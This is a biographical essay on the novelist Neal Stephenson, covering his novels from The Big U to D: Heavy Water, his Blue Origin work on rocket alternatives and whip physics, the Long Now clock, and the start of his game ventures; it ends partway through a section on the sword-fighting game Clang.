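# Neal Stephenson: A Professional Biography

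## Education and novels, from The Big U to D: Heavy Water

Neal Stephenson (born 1959) is an American novelist who writes long books about technology, money and the history of science. Most are science fiction, though several are set in the past. He coined the name "Metaverse" for the shared three-dimensional virtual world in *Snow Crash* (1992). That book and *Cryptonomicon* (1999) won him a devoted following among programmers and technology investors. His admirers include Bill Gates, Sergey Brin, John Carmack and Peter Thiel. *Snow Crash* was required reading on Microsoft's Xbox team, and one founder of Google Earth said that he and his colleagues had modelled the program on software in the novel, though another founder credited the short film *Powers of Ten*. These readers tend to treat Stephenson as a prophet, but much of what they credit him with predicting already existed in some form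 when he wrote, as he often points out.

### Ames and Boston

Stephenson's father was a professor of electrical engineering, and his paternal grandfather was a professor of physics. His mother worked in a biochemistry laboratory, and her father was a professor of biochemistry. The family moved from Fort Meade, Maryland, to Illinois when Stephenson was a baby and settled in 1966 in Ames, Iowa, where he finished high school in 1977. At Boston University he began in physics, then switched to geography because geographers got more time on the university's mainframe. He received his BA in 1981, with a minor in physics.

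His early jobs were scientific too. According to *Neal Stephenson* (1999), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, he spent 1978 and 1979 as a research assistant at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. In 1980 he worked for a Boston environmental group, the Corporation for a Cleaner Commonwealth, and he was also a teaching assistant in the university's physics department. For part of his boyhood he read only science fiction, and his favourites were Andre Norton and Robert Heinlein. He gave it up in high school because he thought, "rightly or wrongly", that there wasn't much worth reading, and he came back to it through William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). Gibson wrote about computers in the kind of vivid prose that Stephenson had come to admire in Hunter Thompson and Tom Wolfe.

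Stephenson typed *The Big U* (1984) in a July heatwave without air conditioning. The plastic ribbon in his typewriter softened and stuck whenever it stopped moving, so he tried to keep typing, and he blames the ribbon for the manuscript's long, rambling sentences. The novel is a campus satire set at American Megaversity, a university that occupies a single enormous building and earns money by storing radioactive waste. Pranks and computer failures there escalate into civil war. Stephenson is not proud of the book. He let it stay out of print until second-hand copies were selling for hundreds of dollars on eBay, then allowed a new edition because he thought it was worse for people to pay that much for the book than to read it.

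*Zodiac* (1988) follows a radical environmentalist who hunts corporate polluters in the waters around Boston, a subject close to Stephenson's 1980 job. Neither book drew much notice. In the *Locus* interview, he estimated that each of his books had about 5,000 readers at the time.

### Snow Crash and the Metaverse

Stephenson and the artist Tony Sheeder began *Snow Crash* as a computer-generated graphic novel. Stephenson had to write his own image-processing software to get the pictures he wanted from a Macintosh, and he later estimated that he had probably spent more hours coding for the book than writing it. The book was published as a novel without the pictures. Its title is his term for an early Macintosh crash that filled the screen with something like television static.

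The story takes place in a Los Angeles that no longer belongs to the United States. The federal government has given up most of its territory and powers to franchises, gated suburbs and private armies. Hiro Protagonist, a hacker who delivers pizza for the Mafia, and Y.T., a teenage courier on a skateboard, investigate Snow Crash, which is at once a drug, an infection carried in blood and a bitmap image that damages the brain of any hacker who looks at it.

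The novel's explanation begins in ancient Sumer. The Sumerian language could program people directly, as code programs a computer, and priests ran society by handing out the programs. A figure named Enki then released a counter-virus that stopped people from processing Sumerian. Human languages split apart as a result, which gave rise to the story of Babel. A media magnate, L. Bob Rife, wants to make people programmable again and control the programs they receive. Stephenson drew here on Julian Jaynes's speculative book about the origin of consciousness, which he had already used in *The Big U*.

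Much of this happens in the Metaverse, a computer-generated universe that Hiro's machine is "drawing onto his goggles and pumping into his earphones". A writer for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes this passage at length. The Metaverse's main thoroughfare, the Street, circles a featureless black planet 65,536 kilometres in circumference (two to the sixteenth power, a number familiar to programmers). The Street exists only as an agreed graphics protocol, and the buildings along it are the visible parts of software made mostly by large corporations. Developers buy plots there. Metavert's *Neal Stephenson* quotes the fifth chapter, which defines avatars as pieces of software, the "audiovisual bodies" that people use to deal with one another in the Metaverse.

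Gibson had already given science fiction "cyberspace", a hallucinatory display of abstract data with lines of light receding like a city at night. Stephenson's version has streets, bodies and neon signs, and the Long Now writer suggests that this familiarity is why the idea caught on so widely. It also has a class system. Rich users see the world in high definition and have high-quality avatars, while the rest log on from public booths and appear in grainy black and white. Duke University's *Of money and the Metaverse* (2025) notes that the virtual world becomes popular in the novel only once avatars can reproduce human facial expressions. The article also calls this world a dystopia and a "strange blueprint" for the companies that later set out to build it.

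Stephenson coined the word "Metaverse", but he was not the first to use "avatar" for a player's on-screen body. The Sanskrit term for a god's descent into bodily form had reached computer games by 1985, with *Ultima IV: Quest of the Avatar*. In 1986 Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer applied it to the player's on-screen body in *Habitat*, an online world that Lucasfilm ran for Commodore 64 owners. The game designer Raph Koster relays Farmer's explanation in *snow crash*. Players then dialled a number and laid the telephone handset in a cradle, reaching into the game through what Farmer called a silver strand, and it seemed natural to think of the player as the deity and the figure on the screen as the incarnation.

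Stephenson corrected the record in the acknowledgments of later editions of *Snow Crash*, where he wrote that he had learned about *Habitat* only after the novel came out, and that it contained "many of the basic features of the Metaverse". David Carmein, who worked at a virtual-reality company, quoted that paragraph in a 1997 online discussion, replying to someone who had heard that Stephenson contacted one of *Habitat*'s makers while still writing the book. The two accounts conflict, but Stephenson's own printed statement deserves more weight than a second-hand rumour. He took the same view in *My Prodigal Brainchild*, a post of March 2026, where he called the basic idea "sort of obvious" once computers had graphics and a network, and thought that people would have invented it repeatedly without him. "All I did was make up a name for it," he wrote, and put it in a novel that a lot of technical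 people read.

That is a little too modest, since the novel also made "avatar" an everyday word and gave a generation of engineers a shared idea of what to build. The literary critic Walter Benn Michaels objected that the plot depends on treating a person who looks at code as if he were a computer receiving it, which leaves no room for what words mean. Richard Rorty saw the book as an example of fiction that leaves its readers knowing rather than hopeful. The novel won no major prize, but it was shortlisted for the British Science Fiction Association and Arthur C. Clarke awards, and *Time* later put it among the hundred best English-language novels since 1923.

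While he was writing it, Stephenson was also trying to earn a living. He and his uncle, the historian George Jewsbury, had heard that Tom Clancy made something like $17 million in a year, so they decided to write thrillers as "Stephen Bury" and use the profits to subsidise the "pathetic career" of Neal Stephenson. *Interface* (1994) is about a presidential candidate with a chip in his brain that feeds him live polling results, so he can adjust to the voters mid-speech. *The Cobweb* followed in 1996. But Stephenson told *Locus* that most people who bought the Bury books did so because they knew he had written them.

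*The Diamond Age* (1995), about a poor girl in a world of molecular manufacturing who gets an illegal copy of an interactive teaching book, won the Hugo and Locus awards. In the 1990s Stephenson also wrote the two essays programmers remember him for. "Mother Earth Mother Board" (1996) is a very long report for *Wired* on the laying of an undersea fibre-optic cable from Britain to Japan. *In the Beginning... Was the Command Line* (1999) is a short book that argues for typing instructions to a computer and against graphical interfaces that hide the machine from its owner. The command line was still a topic when he talked to Rose (2026) in *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions*.

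### Cryptonomicon and the claim about cryptocurrency

*Cryptonomicon* took Stephenson beyond the science-fiction readership, and *Stephenson, Neal* in SF Encyclopedia, the field's standard reference work, calls it his most successful novel. One of its two timelines is set in the Second World War, where the mathematician Lawrence Waterhouse, a friend of Alan Turing, works with an Allied unit that protects the secret that the Allies are reading German ciphers. Each time the Allies act on what they read, they risk giving the secret away, because the Germans could infer it from a run of lucky interceptions. The unit therefore stages accidents and false trails to give the Germans an innocent explanation for Allied successes. Bobby Shaftoe, a Marine, carries out these missions without ever learning the whole reason for them.

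In the 1990s Waterhouse's grandson Randy, a programmer, joins a start-up that wants to build a data haven in Kinakuta, an invented sultanate in Southeast Asia. A data haven is a store of computers in a place whose laws protect the contents, so that no other government can seize or read them. Customers encrypt their data, and the sultan guarantees that nobody will interfere. Randy's partners also plan to issue electronic money from the haven. The search for something to back the money leads to a hoard of wartime gold under the Philippine jungle, where the two timelines meet.

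Stephenson teaches a good deal of real cryptography in *Cryptonomicon*. Bruce Schneier, a professional cryptographer, designed a cipher for the novel that two people can work by hand with a pack of cards, and explained it in an appendix. The novel is named after an imaginary old book to which each generation of codebreakers adds what it knows. Stephenson wanted a title that a seventeenth-century scholar might have chosen. He had heard of Lovecraft's *Necronomicon* but hadn't read Lovecraft.

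Admirers regularly credit this book with foreseeing cryptocurrency, an opinion that *Publishers Weekly* described as common. *You can just read 25 sci-fi books*, a reading list by the infrastructure team at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), goes further and includes cryptocurrency among the wild ideas that Stephenson "comes up with". The programme notes to *Neal Stephenson on Depictions of Reality (Ep. 71)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, mention a half-joking theory that Stephenson is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. According to the same notes, Stephenson insists that he is wrong more often than right.

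The digital currency in *Cryptonomicon* partly resembles Bitcoin, which Nakamoto described in 2008. Both depend on cryptography, neither is issued or controlled by a state, and the people behind both want such money because they distrust governments. Unlike Bitcoin, the novel's currency has a company to issue it, a building to house it and gold to give it value. Bitcoin relies instead on thousands of computers that keep copies of one ledger and agree on each addition through a contest requiring a lot of computation. This shared ledger without an owner was Bitcoin's new invention, and it does not appear in the novel. The closest modern equivalent to the novel's currency is probably the gold-backed digital token, whose holders have to trust whoever keeps the vault.

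The idea of electronic cash predates Stephenson's use of it. The cryptographer David Chaum published a scheme for untraceable digital payments in the early 1980s, and his company DigiCash tried to sell it through banks in the 1990s. Stephenson used the theme twice before *Cryptonomicon*. In *Snow Crash*, the dollar has collapsed partly because people moved their business into encrypted transactions that the government could not tax, and his short story "The Great Simoleon Caper" (1995) is about an electronic currency. *Cryptonomicon* explained the motives and some of the mathematics, in an entertaining way, to people who would later build or fund such systems. One of them was Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z. In Quartz's *Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz says he keeps coming back*, he recommends the novel as a companion to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 tract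 about the decline of the nation state. His recommendation is good evidence that the novel was influential, but much weaker evidence that it was prophetic.

The novel won the Locus Award in 2000 and entered the Hall of Fame of the Prometheus Award, a libertarian prize, in 2013. Stephenson originally planned a third timeline, set two generations in the future. He cut it because the other two were finished and the book was already as long as a book could be, and he told Locus the future story would come later.

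### From the Baroque Cycle to the bomb

Stephenson then went back three centuries with the Baroque Cycle, three very large volumes (*Quicksilver* in 2003, *The Confusion* and *The System of the World* in 2004) that follow ancestors of the Waterhouses and Shaftoes through the lifetimes of Newton and Leibniz. The cycle has pirates, alchemy, court intrigue and an apparently immortal character, Enoch Root, who also appears in *Cryptonomicon*. To give the old codebook an origin, Stephenson borrows a real treatise on cryptography by the clergyman John Wilkins and renames it *Cryptonomicon*.

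The critics at SF Encyclopedia think the books are really about money, though they look at first like a history of the scientific revolution. Europeans stop thinking of money as gold and start to think of it as currency, which has its worth in exchange. This contrasts oddly with the previous novel, whose heroes want to back digital money with gold. *Quicksilver* won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, the other two volumes shared a Locus Award in 2005, and *The System of the World* also won that year's Prometheus Award.

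*Anathem* (2008), about monks who do mathematics, won another Locus Award. Stephenson then chaired the company behind *The Mongoliad*, a serial by several authors that was published in print in three volumes from 2012. *Reamde* (2011) is a contemporary thriller named after a computer virus, whose name is a misspelling of "Read Me". The virus spreads through an online role-playing game that has its own money and that criminals use to launder funds. It sets Russian gangsters, Chinese hackers and Islamist terrorists chasing one another across several countries, and the game soon disappears from the story. Stephenson published the essay collection *Some Remarks* in 2012, the disaster novel *Seveneves* (Prometheus Award, 2016) in 2015, and *The Rise and Fall of D.O.D.O.*, a time-travel story written with Nicole Galland, in 2017.

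*Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019) continues the story of Richard Forthrast, the games entrepreneur from *Reamde*. He dies, and a computer runs a scan of his brain. He wakes without his memories in an empty digital world and builds a land there, which he rules until the avatar of a rival tycoon arrives to challenge him. In the physical world, people no longer share a common set of facts. An internet hoax persuades much of the public that a nuclear bomb has destroyed the town of Moab, Utah, and many still believe it years later, although anyone can drive there and see that the town is intact.

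*Termination Shock* (2021) is set nearer the present. A Texan billionaire, tired of waiting for governments to deal with climate change, builds a huge gun and fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Low-lying countries such as the Netherlands stand to gain, but others could lose their rain, and in the novel they act on that fear. The title is climate researchers' term for the sudden rebound in temperature that would follow if such a scheme were stopped.

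Since then he has been writing Bomb Light, a series about the origins of nuclear weapons. *Polostan* (2024) follows a young woman from the American West into the Soviet Union of the 1930s. *D: Heavy Water*, published in October 2026, carries the story from 1934 to the middle of 1940. D is an old chemical symbol for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Water made with deuterium slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium, so heavy water became a strategic material before anybody had a bomb. Stephenson explained in *What I've been up to* (2025), a post in his newsletter Graphomane, that most accounts begin with the Manhattan Project and skimp on the decade before it. He wanted to move the focus back a few years, mixing real events and invention as he had in the Baroque Cycle. He discussed the same neglected history in *The untold story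 behind the race for the atomic bomb* (2026), an interview with Reason from the month the novel came out.

### Length, digression and endings

Complaints that Stephenson's books are too long, stop the story for lectures, and end badly have been fairly constant for thirty years. The critics at SF Encyclopedia, who admire him, write of the "sometimes alarming length" of the Baroque Cycle and suspect that his main failing is not noticing when he has already made a point. They also think this failing is tied to his strength, because the pleasure of the books lies in how much information they hold. *Polostan* was his shortest novel in some time, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels (Ep. 226)* (2024), Cowen was sorry that it wasn't longer. Stephenson seems unrepentant about the lectures. In August 2025 he published "Say it, don't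 show it" in *Graphomane* and billed it as a contrarian take on exposition.

The endings of Stephenson's novels led to a public argument. The a16z reading list recommended *Snow Crash*, *The Diamond Age*, *Cryptonomicon*, *Anathem* and *Seveneves*, but misspelled Stephenson's name and warned that "most of these books don't have endings (they literally stop mid-sentence)". Further down, it praised the Baroque Cycle because "it has endings!"

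Stephenson replied to the claim that his books break off mid-sentence in *A Remarkable Assertion from A16Z*, on 28 November 2025. He accepted that some readers dislike his endings, and he could see why *The Diamond Age* and *Seveneves* frustrate people who want a firm conclusion, which he had not been trying to provide. He did not accept that criticism of *Snow Crash*, where the villain loses, the main antagonists die and Y.T. goes home to her mother. But whether a book stops mid-sentence, he said, is a question of fact. None of his do, anybody could have checked, and the claim reflected badly on him and his editors.

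Stephenson's best guess was that an AI had written the sentence and a human had pasted it in unread, though he also considered a truncated pirate copy and a bad translation. He worried that new language models would train on the error because it came from a respectable firm, and then repeat it. A reader later went through the list's public editing history and posted a different account under Stephenson's post. According to the reader, an AI coding tool had drafted the blurbs in July, and its version merely called Stephenson's endings abrupt, like a program crashing in the middle of a function. People rewrote the joke for non-programmers, then shortened it into a false statement. If the reader is right, Stephenson's guess was about half correct, since an AI wrote the first draft but people introduced the error.

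Stephenson returned to the subject in *Updates to Two Previous Posts*, published on Graphomane on 18 July 2026. He had just learned that Matt Bornstein, the a16z piece's author, had replied publicly a day after the original complaint. Stephenson called the reply "very reasonable", recommended Bornstein's writing on AI, and did not discuss again who or what had written the sentence.

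## Blue Origin, the Long Now clock and the novels they fed

While writing the Baroque Cycle, Stephenson also worked at Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos and originally called Blue Operations LLC. People sometimes credit Stephenson with talking Bezos into the venture. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about this in 2021, Stephenson said Bezos hadn't needed much convincing because he had been thinking about space since he was five. In 1999, the two planned to have a small staff spend a few years looking for ways to get to space, including strange ones.

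### Scouting for alternatives to the rocket

Stephenson's *Blue Origin*, a short page on his website, gives his own account of the job. He was the only employee "for a little while", then held the title of Member, Technical Staff, like nearly everyone else there. He wired up Ethernet cable, ran a plate grinder and cleaned rocket parts of any residue that might react with hydrogen peroxide. But he put most of his effort into alternatives to conventional rockets, mainly filling notebooks in Mathematica, a mathematics program.

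He soon found that whenever he invented a new way to make things go fast, someone in Russia or elsewhere had thought of it and done the calculations fifty years earlier. So he stopped inventing and looked for their work instead. His colleague George Dyson was the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Project Orion, a scheme to drive a large spacecraft by exploding atomic bombs behind it. Stephenson told Fridman that obtaining a large number of atomic bombs was "probably out of scope" for a private company. George Dyson found an old film of a small Orion prototype that ran on plastic explosive.

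Lasers looked more practical. In a scheme that Freeman Dyson worked on with Arthur Kantrowitz, a laser on the ground fires a pulse at a block of ice on the back of the vehicle. The pulse flashes a thin layer of ice into steam, which turns into plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity. Plasma is opaque, so it absorbs the rest of the pulse, gets much hotter and pushes the ice forward. Once the plasma clears, the laser fires again. The energy source stays on the ground, and the vehicle gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than it would by burning fuel. The physicist Jordin Kare had a gentler version in which many lasers warm a heat exchanger, and Kevin Parkin worked on doing the same with microwaves.

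Around 2003 or 2004, Blue Origin settled on chemical rockets, with space tourism as its first business, which ended most of the work Stephenson had been doing. He made himself "semi-useful" with trajectory analysis, calculating the paths rockets would fly, and left on good terms in late 2006.

Some biographies describe Stephenson as a part-time adviser. "Part-time" is probably right. Kevin Kelly, who knew him through the clock project described below, wrote in The Technium's *Neal Stephenson and the 10,000-Year Clock* (2008) that Stephenson spent half of each day writing and the other half in a workshop. It is hard to see how he could otherwise have finished three enormous novels by 2004. "Adviser" fits less well because he also ground plates and installed the network. The evidence for this work is mostly his own account, but his claims are modest, and Kelly also mentions hardware experiments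 at Blue Origin.

Stephenson kept up the half-day habit after he left. According to Kelly, by 2008 he was working in a laboratory owned by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, whose company Intellectual Ventures develops and buys patents. Kelly calls it a "patent factory" and doesn't name anything Stephenson invented there.

### Whips and chain-flingers

One of the stranger candidates at Blue Origin was a machine that staff called an Aitkenator or, more casually, a chain-flinger. The name probably honours John Aitken, a Victorian physicist who experimented with fast-moving loops of chain. After a former colleague sent him a video of such a machine, Stephenson went back to his old notes and wrote four posts between 28 December 2025 and 3 January 2026 under the title "Kinetik der Kontinua", German for the kinetics of continuous media. In *KdK (Kinetik der Kontinua)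 part 1*, he disclaims any original contribution, explaining that he went to the library, found the papers and translated them.

In a chain-flinger, a motor drives a closed loop of chain so fast that the loop stands up in the air. Everything depends on the bend at the top, where the chain turns round and comes back down. The engineer W. Kucharski, who worked in Berlin in the 1930s, analysed moving chains as two straight parts joined by a travelling bend, which he called a *Knickstelle*. The chain runs through the bend as if over a pulley, although there is no pulley there. Changing the chain's direction takes an inward force, and the tension in the chain supplies it. Graphomane's *KdK part 3* gives Kucharski's formula:

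tension = (mass per metre of chain) × (speed through the bend)²

The width of the bend cancels out of the calculation, because a tighter bend turns the chain more sharply but has less chain in it. Stephenson finds it "intensely counterintuitive" that a moving bend can persist under tension, since pulling on an ordinary slack rope straightens it.

The formula also shows how fast the chain must go. Each side of the loop hangs from the bend, so the tension must be at least the weight of one side, which is the mass per metre times the height times gravity. The mass per metre cancels, and the speed squared must exceed gravity times height. A loop one kilometre high therefore needs a chain speed of about 100 metres per second, and a 20-kilometre loop needs about 440, which is faster than sound at ground level. Both figures ignore air resistance and friction, which a real machine would also have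 to overcome.

A whip obeys the same physics but has one free end. Suppose a uniform chain of length L is flying lengthwise at speed v₀ when somebody catches the front end and holds it still. The chain doubles back on itself. The caught part stops and grows longer, while the part still moving gets shorter. A hand that holds still does no work, so if nothing is lost to friction, all the original energy stays in the shrinking part that still moves. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, and the moving mass is proportional to the moving length x, so

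v = v₀ × √(L/x)

When only a hundredth of the chain is still moving, that part moves ten times as fast as the whole chain did at the start. If a ten-metre chain started at 35 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, its last ten centimetres would travel at 350 metres per second, just above the speed of sound.

Guo, Zheng and Palffy-Muhoray (2022), in *Whip dynamics in a freely falling chain*, derive the same result from momentum. They take the tension to be equal on both sides of the bend, which amounts to assuming the chain loses no energy. The bend moves at half the speed of the free part, and the tension there pulls the free part forward. In their equations, most of the acceleration comes near the end. The speed has only doubled after seven-eighths of the total time and reaches ten times its starting value in the last thousandth.

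They tested the idea in an abandoned stairwell at Kent State University, where they draped 61 metres of steel ball-chain over a pipe and pulled one side down until it began to slip. After about two seconds the chain lifted off the pipe. The bend climbed some seven metres and left bits of chain embedded in the ceiling tiles, and the tip broke into small fragments. Stephenson had also come across a medical case of whips shedding their ends, which he recounts in *A medical mystery from postwar Germany* (2025). An eye doctor found millimetre-long copper rods floating in the eyes of truck drivers. Short of fuel at the end of the war, the drivers had used animals to pull their trucks and made whips from copper braid.

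The best measurement in the series is much older. In 1927 Z. Carrière, a physicist in Toulouse, wanted to know why a whip sounded like a passing rifle bullet. Graphomane's *KdK part 4* describes the machine he built, in which a stretched rubber strip jerked a cord over a pulley so that it cracked in the same place every time. He photographed the cord by the light of electric sparks, and some of the photographs showed speeds above 300 metres per second. But the cord reached its top speed for only about a ten-thousandth of a second, too briefly for him to photograph it twice at that speed. He then spun two soot-covered wooden drums beside the whip. The shock wave blew a slanting line in the soot, and from the slant and the drums' known speed he worked out that the tip was moving at 350 metres per second or more, faster than sound at 343. Stephenson once built a copy of the whip-cracking part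 and reports that it works.

The square-root formula agrees with Kucharski's analysis, in which the free end's speed becomes infinite at the last instant. A real whip can't reach infinite speed. Kucharski understood that the last of the moving part eventually disappears into the bend, and that the chain then thrashes about in a way his model couldn't describe. The model also leaves out air resistance, stiffness and friction, and the simple version leaves out gravity. Most bullwhips also taper, and Scientific American's *How can the extremity of a whip travel faster than the speed* explains that the bend carries energy from heavy leather into lighter leather, so the tip can gain more speed than a uniform chain's would. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Alain Goriely and Tyler McMillen concluded that the crack comes from the loop, not the tip.

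A whip that cracks upward can lift a weight. One end of the chain is fixed to the ground, and the chain rises to a bend, then hangs down to the payload. As long as the tension in the bend exceeds the weight below it, the payload rises. Reading about this 25 years ago made Stephenson "sit up a little straighter", but he says a giant whip or chain-flinger could "absolutely not" put something into orbit.

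It might still help a rocket, because a rocket has to lift the fuel it will burn later, so the amount it needs grows exponentially with the speed it must gain. Stephenson's example is an old proposal to launch the space shuttle from a jet-driven barge on the equator. The Earth's rotation would have given it about 200 km/h more than at Cape Canaveral, and the jets another 100. This is about 1 per cent of the 29,000 km/h needed for orbit, but it has a larger effect on payload. With 300 km/h less to gain, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, treated as a single stage, ends its burn with about 2.4 per cent more mass. The empty rocket weighs the same as before, so all of the extra mass can be payload. If the payload was a third of what reached orbit, it grows by about 7 per cent.

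Stephenson's favourite way of giving a rocket a head start is a tower 20 to 25 kilometres high, an idea that Geoff Landis had already studied systematically. Stephenson later wrote a short story about building one. The whips were only "a sentimental favorite for a minute", because he liked how they would look. He thinks somebody could build a small one as performance art, but the heavy chain would come down fast after throwing its load.

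### Seveneves

Stephenson used the chains in *Seveneves* (2015). The Moon breaks apart in the first sentence, and nobody discovers why. A scientist works out that the pieces will keep colliding and that within two years they will rain down and destroy life on Earth's surface. The bombardment will last about 5,000 years. Governments rush to put a small part of humanity in orbit, using the International Space Station and whatever rockets they can build, and most of the book is about how badly this goes. The novel grew out of Stephenson's reading at Blue Origin about space debris, which can collide and break into more debris.

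Rhys Aitken, an engineer on the station, experiments with chains in weightlessness. In the last third of the novel, 5,000 years later, the survivors' descendants use moving chains and whips as ordinary machinery. A commenter at Boing Boing's *What happens when you whip a large chain* recommended that part of the book for its chain physics, and a reader of the first "Kinetik der Kontinua" post said it explained a lot about the novel. The idea suited fiction better than engineering because people living in orbit already have the speed that a chain on the ground can't give them.

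Those descendants are baffled by the civilisation that came before them. A review in The New Atlantis connected their contempt for a society that spent its inventiveness on Snapchat and Tinder with an argument Stephenson had been making since his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*. In it, he recalled watching the Gemini missions as a small child and the last space shuttle launch at 51, and asked, "Where's my donut-shaped space station?"

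### Are rockets a historical accident?

Stephenson attempts an answer in *Space Stasis* (Slate, 2011). He argues that big rockets exist only because of an unlikely run of events. Hitler poured resources into the V-2, a poor weapon for the money. At the same time, a separate programme produced the atomic bomb, which gave large rockets something worth carrying. Stalin wanted the bomb too. Missiles were the best way to deliver it, and because the two enemies were on opposite sides of the world, the missiles had to come close to reaching orbit. Finally, the superpowers competed through space flight, with little regard for cost. Stephenson cites an estimate of $4 trillion for each side's nuclear weapons and missiles. He thinks that without these events, societies that wanted satellites might have looked for another way to launch them.

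The second half of the essay is about lock-in, the way an early choice becomes too expensive to undo. Engineers design satellites to survive the shaking and noise of a rocket. Satellites are so valuable that their owners insure the launch, and insurers want a track record, which no new kind of launcher has. The law favours existing rockets and launch pads, and Congress likes contractors spread over many districts. Kare, who helped Stephenson with the essay, described a loop in which expensive launches lead to expensive, long-lived satellites. Those satellites need few launches, so launches stay expensive. Stephenson compared rocket engineers to climbers who had almost reached the top of a hill that a maniac picked, while nobody was crossing the valley to the higher hills nearby. He called any game-changing improvement to the rocket itself "a physical impossibility".

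Reason's *You Know Who Else Used Rockets?* objected within days that sticking with what you have can be sensible. A society that already has the factories and trained engineers may save money by using them, even if it knows of a better method. This is a fair point against the essay's tone, because lock-in is a mistake only if the alternative would have repaid the cost of switching, and Stephenson never worked out whether lasers or towers would have.

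SpaceX then weakened the argument more than any critic did. It landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and flew one again in 2017. A space journalist interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *my chat transcript with space journalist* put the price of a Falcon 9 launch at $67 or $68 million and SpaceX's own cost of reflying one at about $15 million. SpaceX hasn't passed that saving on to outside customers, whose price has risen from $60 million. But SpaceX is its own largest customer, and it has reversed Kare's loop by using the cheap flights to launch thousands of mass-produced Starlink satellites.

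The prediction in *Space Stasis* was wrong. Stephenson was probably right that chemical engines had little efficiency left to gain, but the big saving came from reusing them. The essay's historical account is sounder, though it can't prove that a world without the V-2 would have developed something better.

Blue Origin also bet on reusable rockets. Its large rocket, New Glenn, flew successfully in November 2025 but exploded on the launch pad during an engine test in May 2026. In August, Phelan (2026) reported in *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad* that the company had identified the cause. Bezos had funded the company himself for 26 years, but Popa (2026) reported in *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last* that by July he was seeking about $10 billion from outside investors at a valuation of $130 billion.

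None of this seems to have changed Stephenson's mind much. In August 2022, five years after the first reflight, Politico asked him to name an overhyped technology and he chose rockets. Slashdot's *Neal Stephenson Thinks Rockets are an Overhyped Technology* reproduces his answer, which doesn't mention reuse. He again called chemical rockets a historical accident, said that beaming energy to vehicles with lasers or microwaves "seems like a doable project right now", and thought that a very tall tower could change the economics of space flight.

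Many of the Slashdot readers who replied were rude, but some offered calculations. One calculated that, for a payload of about 900 kilograms in a low orbit, reaching orbital speed takes nearly twenty times as much energy as reaching the altitude. A tower helps with the altitude and gets the rocket above the thickest air, but it hardly reduces the energy needed for speed. Another reader cited a rule of thumb of one megawatt of beamed power per kilogram of payload, which for a 100-tonne load means 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors. A third pointed out that fuel is only a small part of what a launch costs, so saving fuel with expensive new equipment may lose money. Stephenson had one ally with relevant experience, a space systems engineer who had worked for Boeing and NASA. He agreed that better methods exist, including hypersonic gas guns, and that modified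 missiles had simply come first. But he added that such a gun would need many launches to pay for itself.

### The clock and Anathem

Bezos has also paid for much of the Clock of the Long Now, which is being built inside a mountain on land he owns in Texas. The computer designer Danny Hillis conceived it as a mechanical clock that would run for 10,000 years. He and Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, helped start the Long Now Foundation around it. The foundation hopes the clock will inspire new myths. In *ANATHEM by Neal Stephenson* (2008), Hillis lists Stephenson as a charter member of the foundation.

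In 1998, according to Kelly (other accounts say 1999), Hillis asked some friends to sketch what such a clock might look like. Stephenson sent several drawings. One shows a sphere inside several rings of wall, which Hillis's team didn't build. The walls have openings that line up at set times. The outermost wall opens once an hour to let tourists and school parties in and out, and the intervals get longer towards the centre, where Stephenson imagined "clock monks" who would spend their lives in contemplation and help look after the clock.

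Stephenson used his ideas for the Long Now clock in *Anathem*, which is set on a planet called Arbre. Scholars there have lived apart from the outside world for thousands of years, in walled communities each built around a great clock. They own almost nothing and do without most machines. Each community is divided into cloisters whose gates open for ten days every one, ten, hundred or thousand years, depending on how long the residents have agreed to be cut off. The arrangement protects knowledge from fashion and politics, because scholars behind the thousand-year gate can keep working on a problem while societies outside rise and fall. Even so, outsiders have sacked the communities three times.

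The scholars keep their calendar by the clock and wind it every day. The narrator, Erasmas, belongs to the ten-year cloister and to a team of young men who wind the clock by hand in a ceremony the whole community attends. When an alien ship appears in orbit, the government outside needs people who understand physics and geometry, so it orders the scholars out before their gates are due to open.

Hillis wrote that the novel's clock is not the Long Now's but is "not entirely unrelated" to it. The foundation said that Stephenson had used much of the mechanism its engineers designed. He had visited both of its clock sites, in Nevada and Texas, with Brand, Hillis and Alexander Rose, who was building the clock. The novel's monks made the foundation slightly uneasy. Kelly wrote that the foundation had always resisted turning itself into a religion, although religions may have the best record of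 lasting a long time. He illustrated his post with a photograph of Brand in a hooded Moroccan robe, standing over the prototype clock on the last night of 1999.

Long Now Foundation's *ANATHEM Book Launch Event* (2008) describes the foundation's launch party for the novel in San Francisco on 9 September 2008, which more than 900 people attended. It began with mathematical chants that the composer David Stutz had written for the book. Stephenson read the first few pages and then talked with Brand and Hillis, and there was a demonstration of "shovel-fu", a martial art from the novel. Long Now Foundation's *Termination Shock* (2021) records his fifth Long Now talk, on 17 November 2021, the day after that novel came out. He read from the book and discussed it with Rose.

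## Games and virtual worlds: Clang, Magic Leap, Lamina1 and Whenere

At Blue Origin, Stephenson mostly evaluated other people's ideas. In his later ventures he was usually a founder or the head of a creative team, and the products were much closer to his novels.

### Subutai and Clang

Subutai Corporation, the Seattle company Stephenson chaired, was named after a Mongol general. In 2010 it launched *The Mongoliad*, a serial that subscribers read on the web or in an app, about a band of knights during the Mongol invasion of Europe in 1241. Stephenson and several of his co-writers practised historical European sword-fighting together and thought video games portrayed it badly.

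In Clang, the player would hold a motion controller and the blade on the screen would follow the hand, so that real sword techniques would work. Most games instead play a stored animation of a sword stroke when the player presses a button. Motion control is harder than it sounds because when two virtual blades meet, the one on the screen has to stop, but the player's hand has hit nothing and keeps going.

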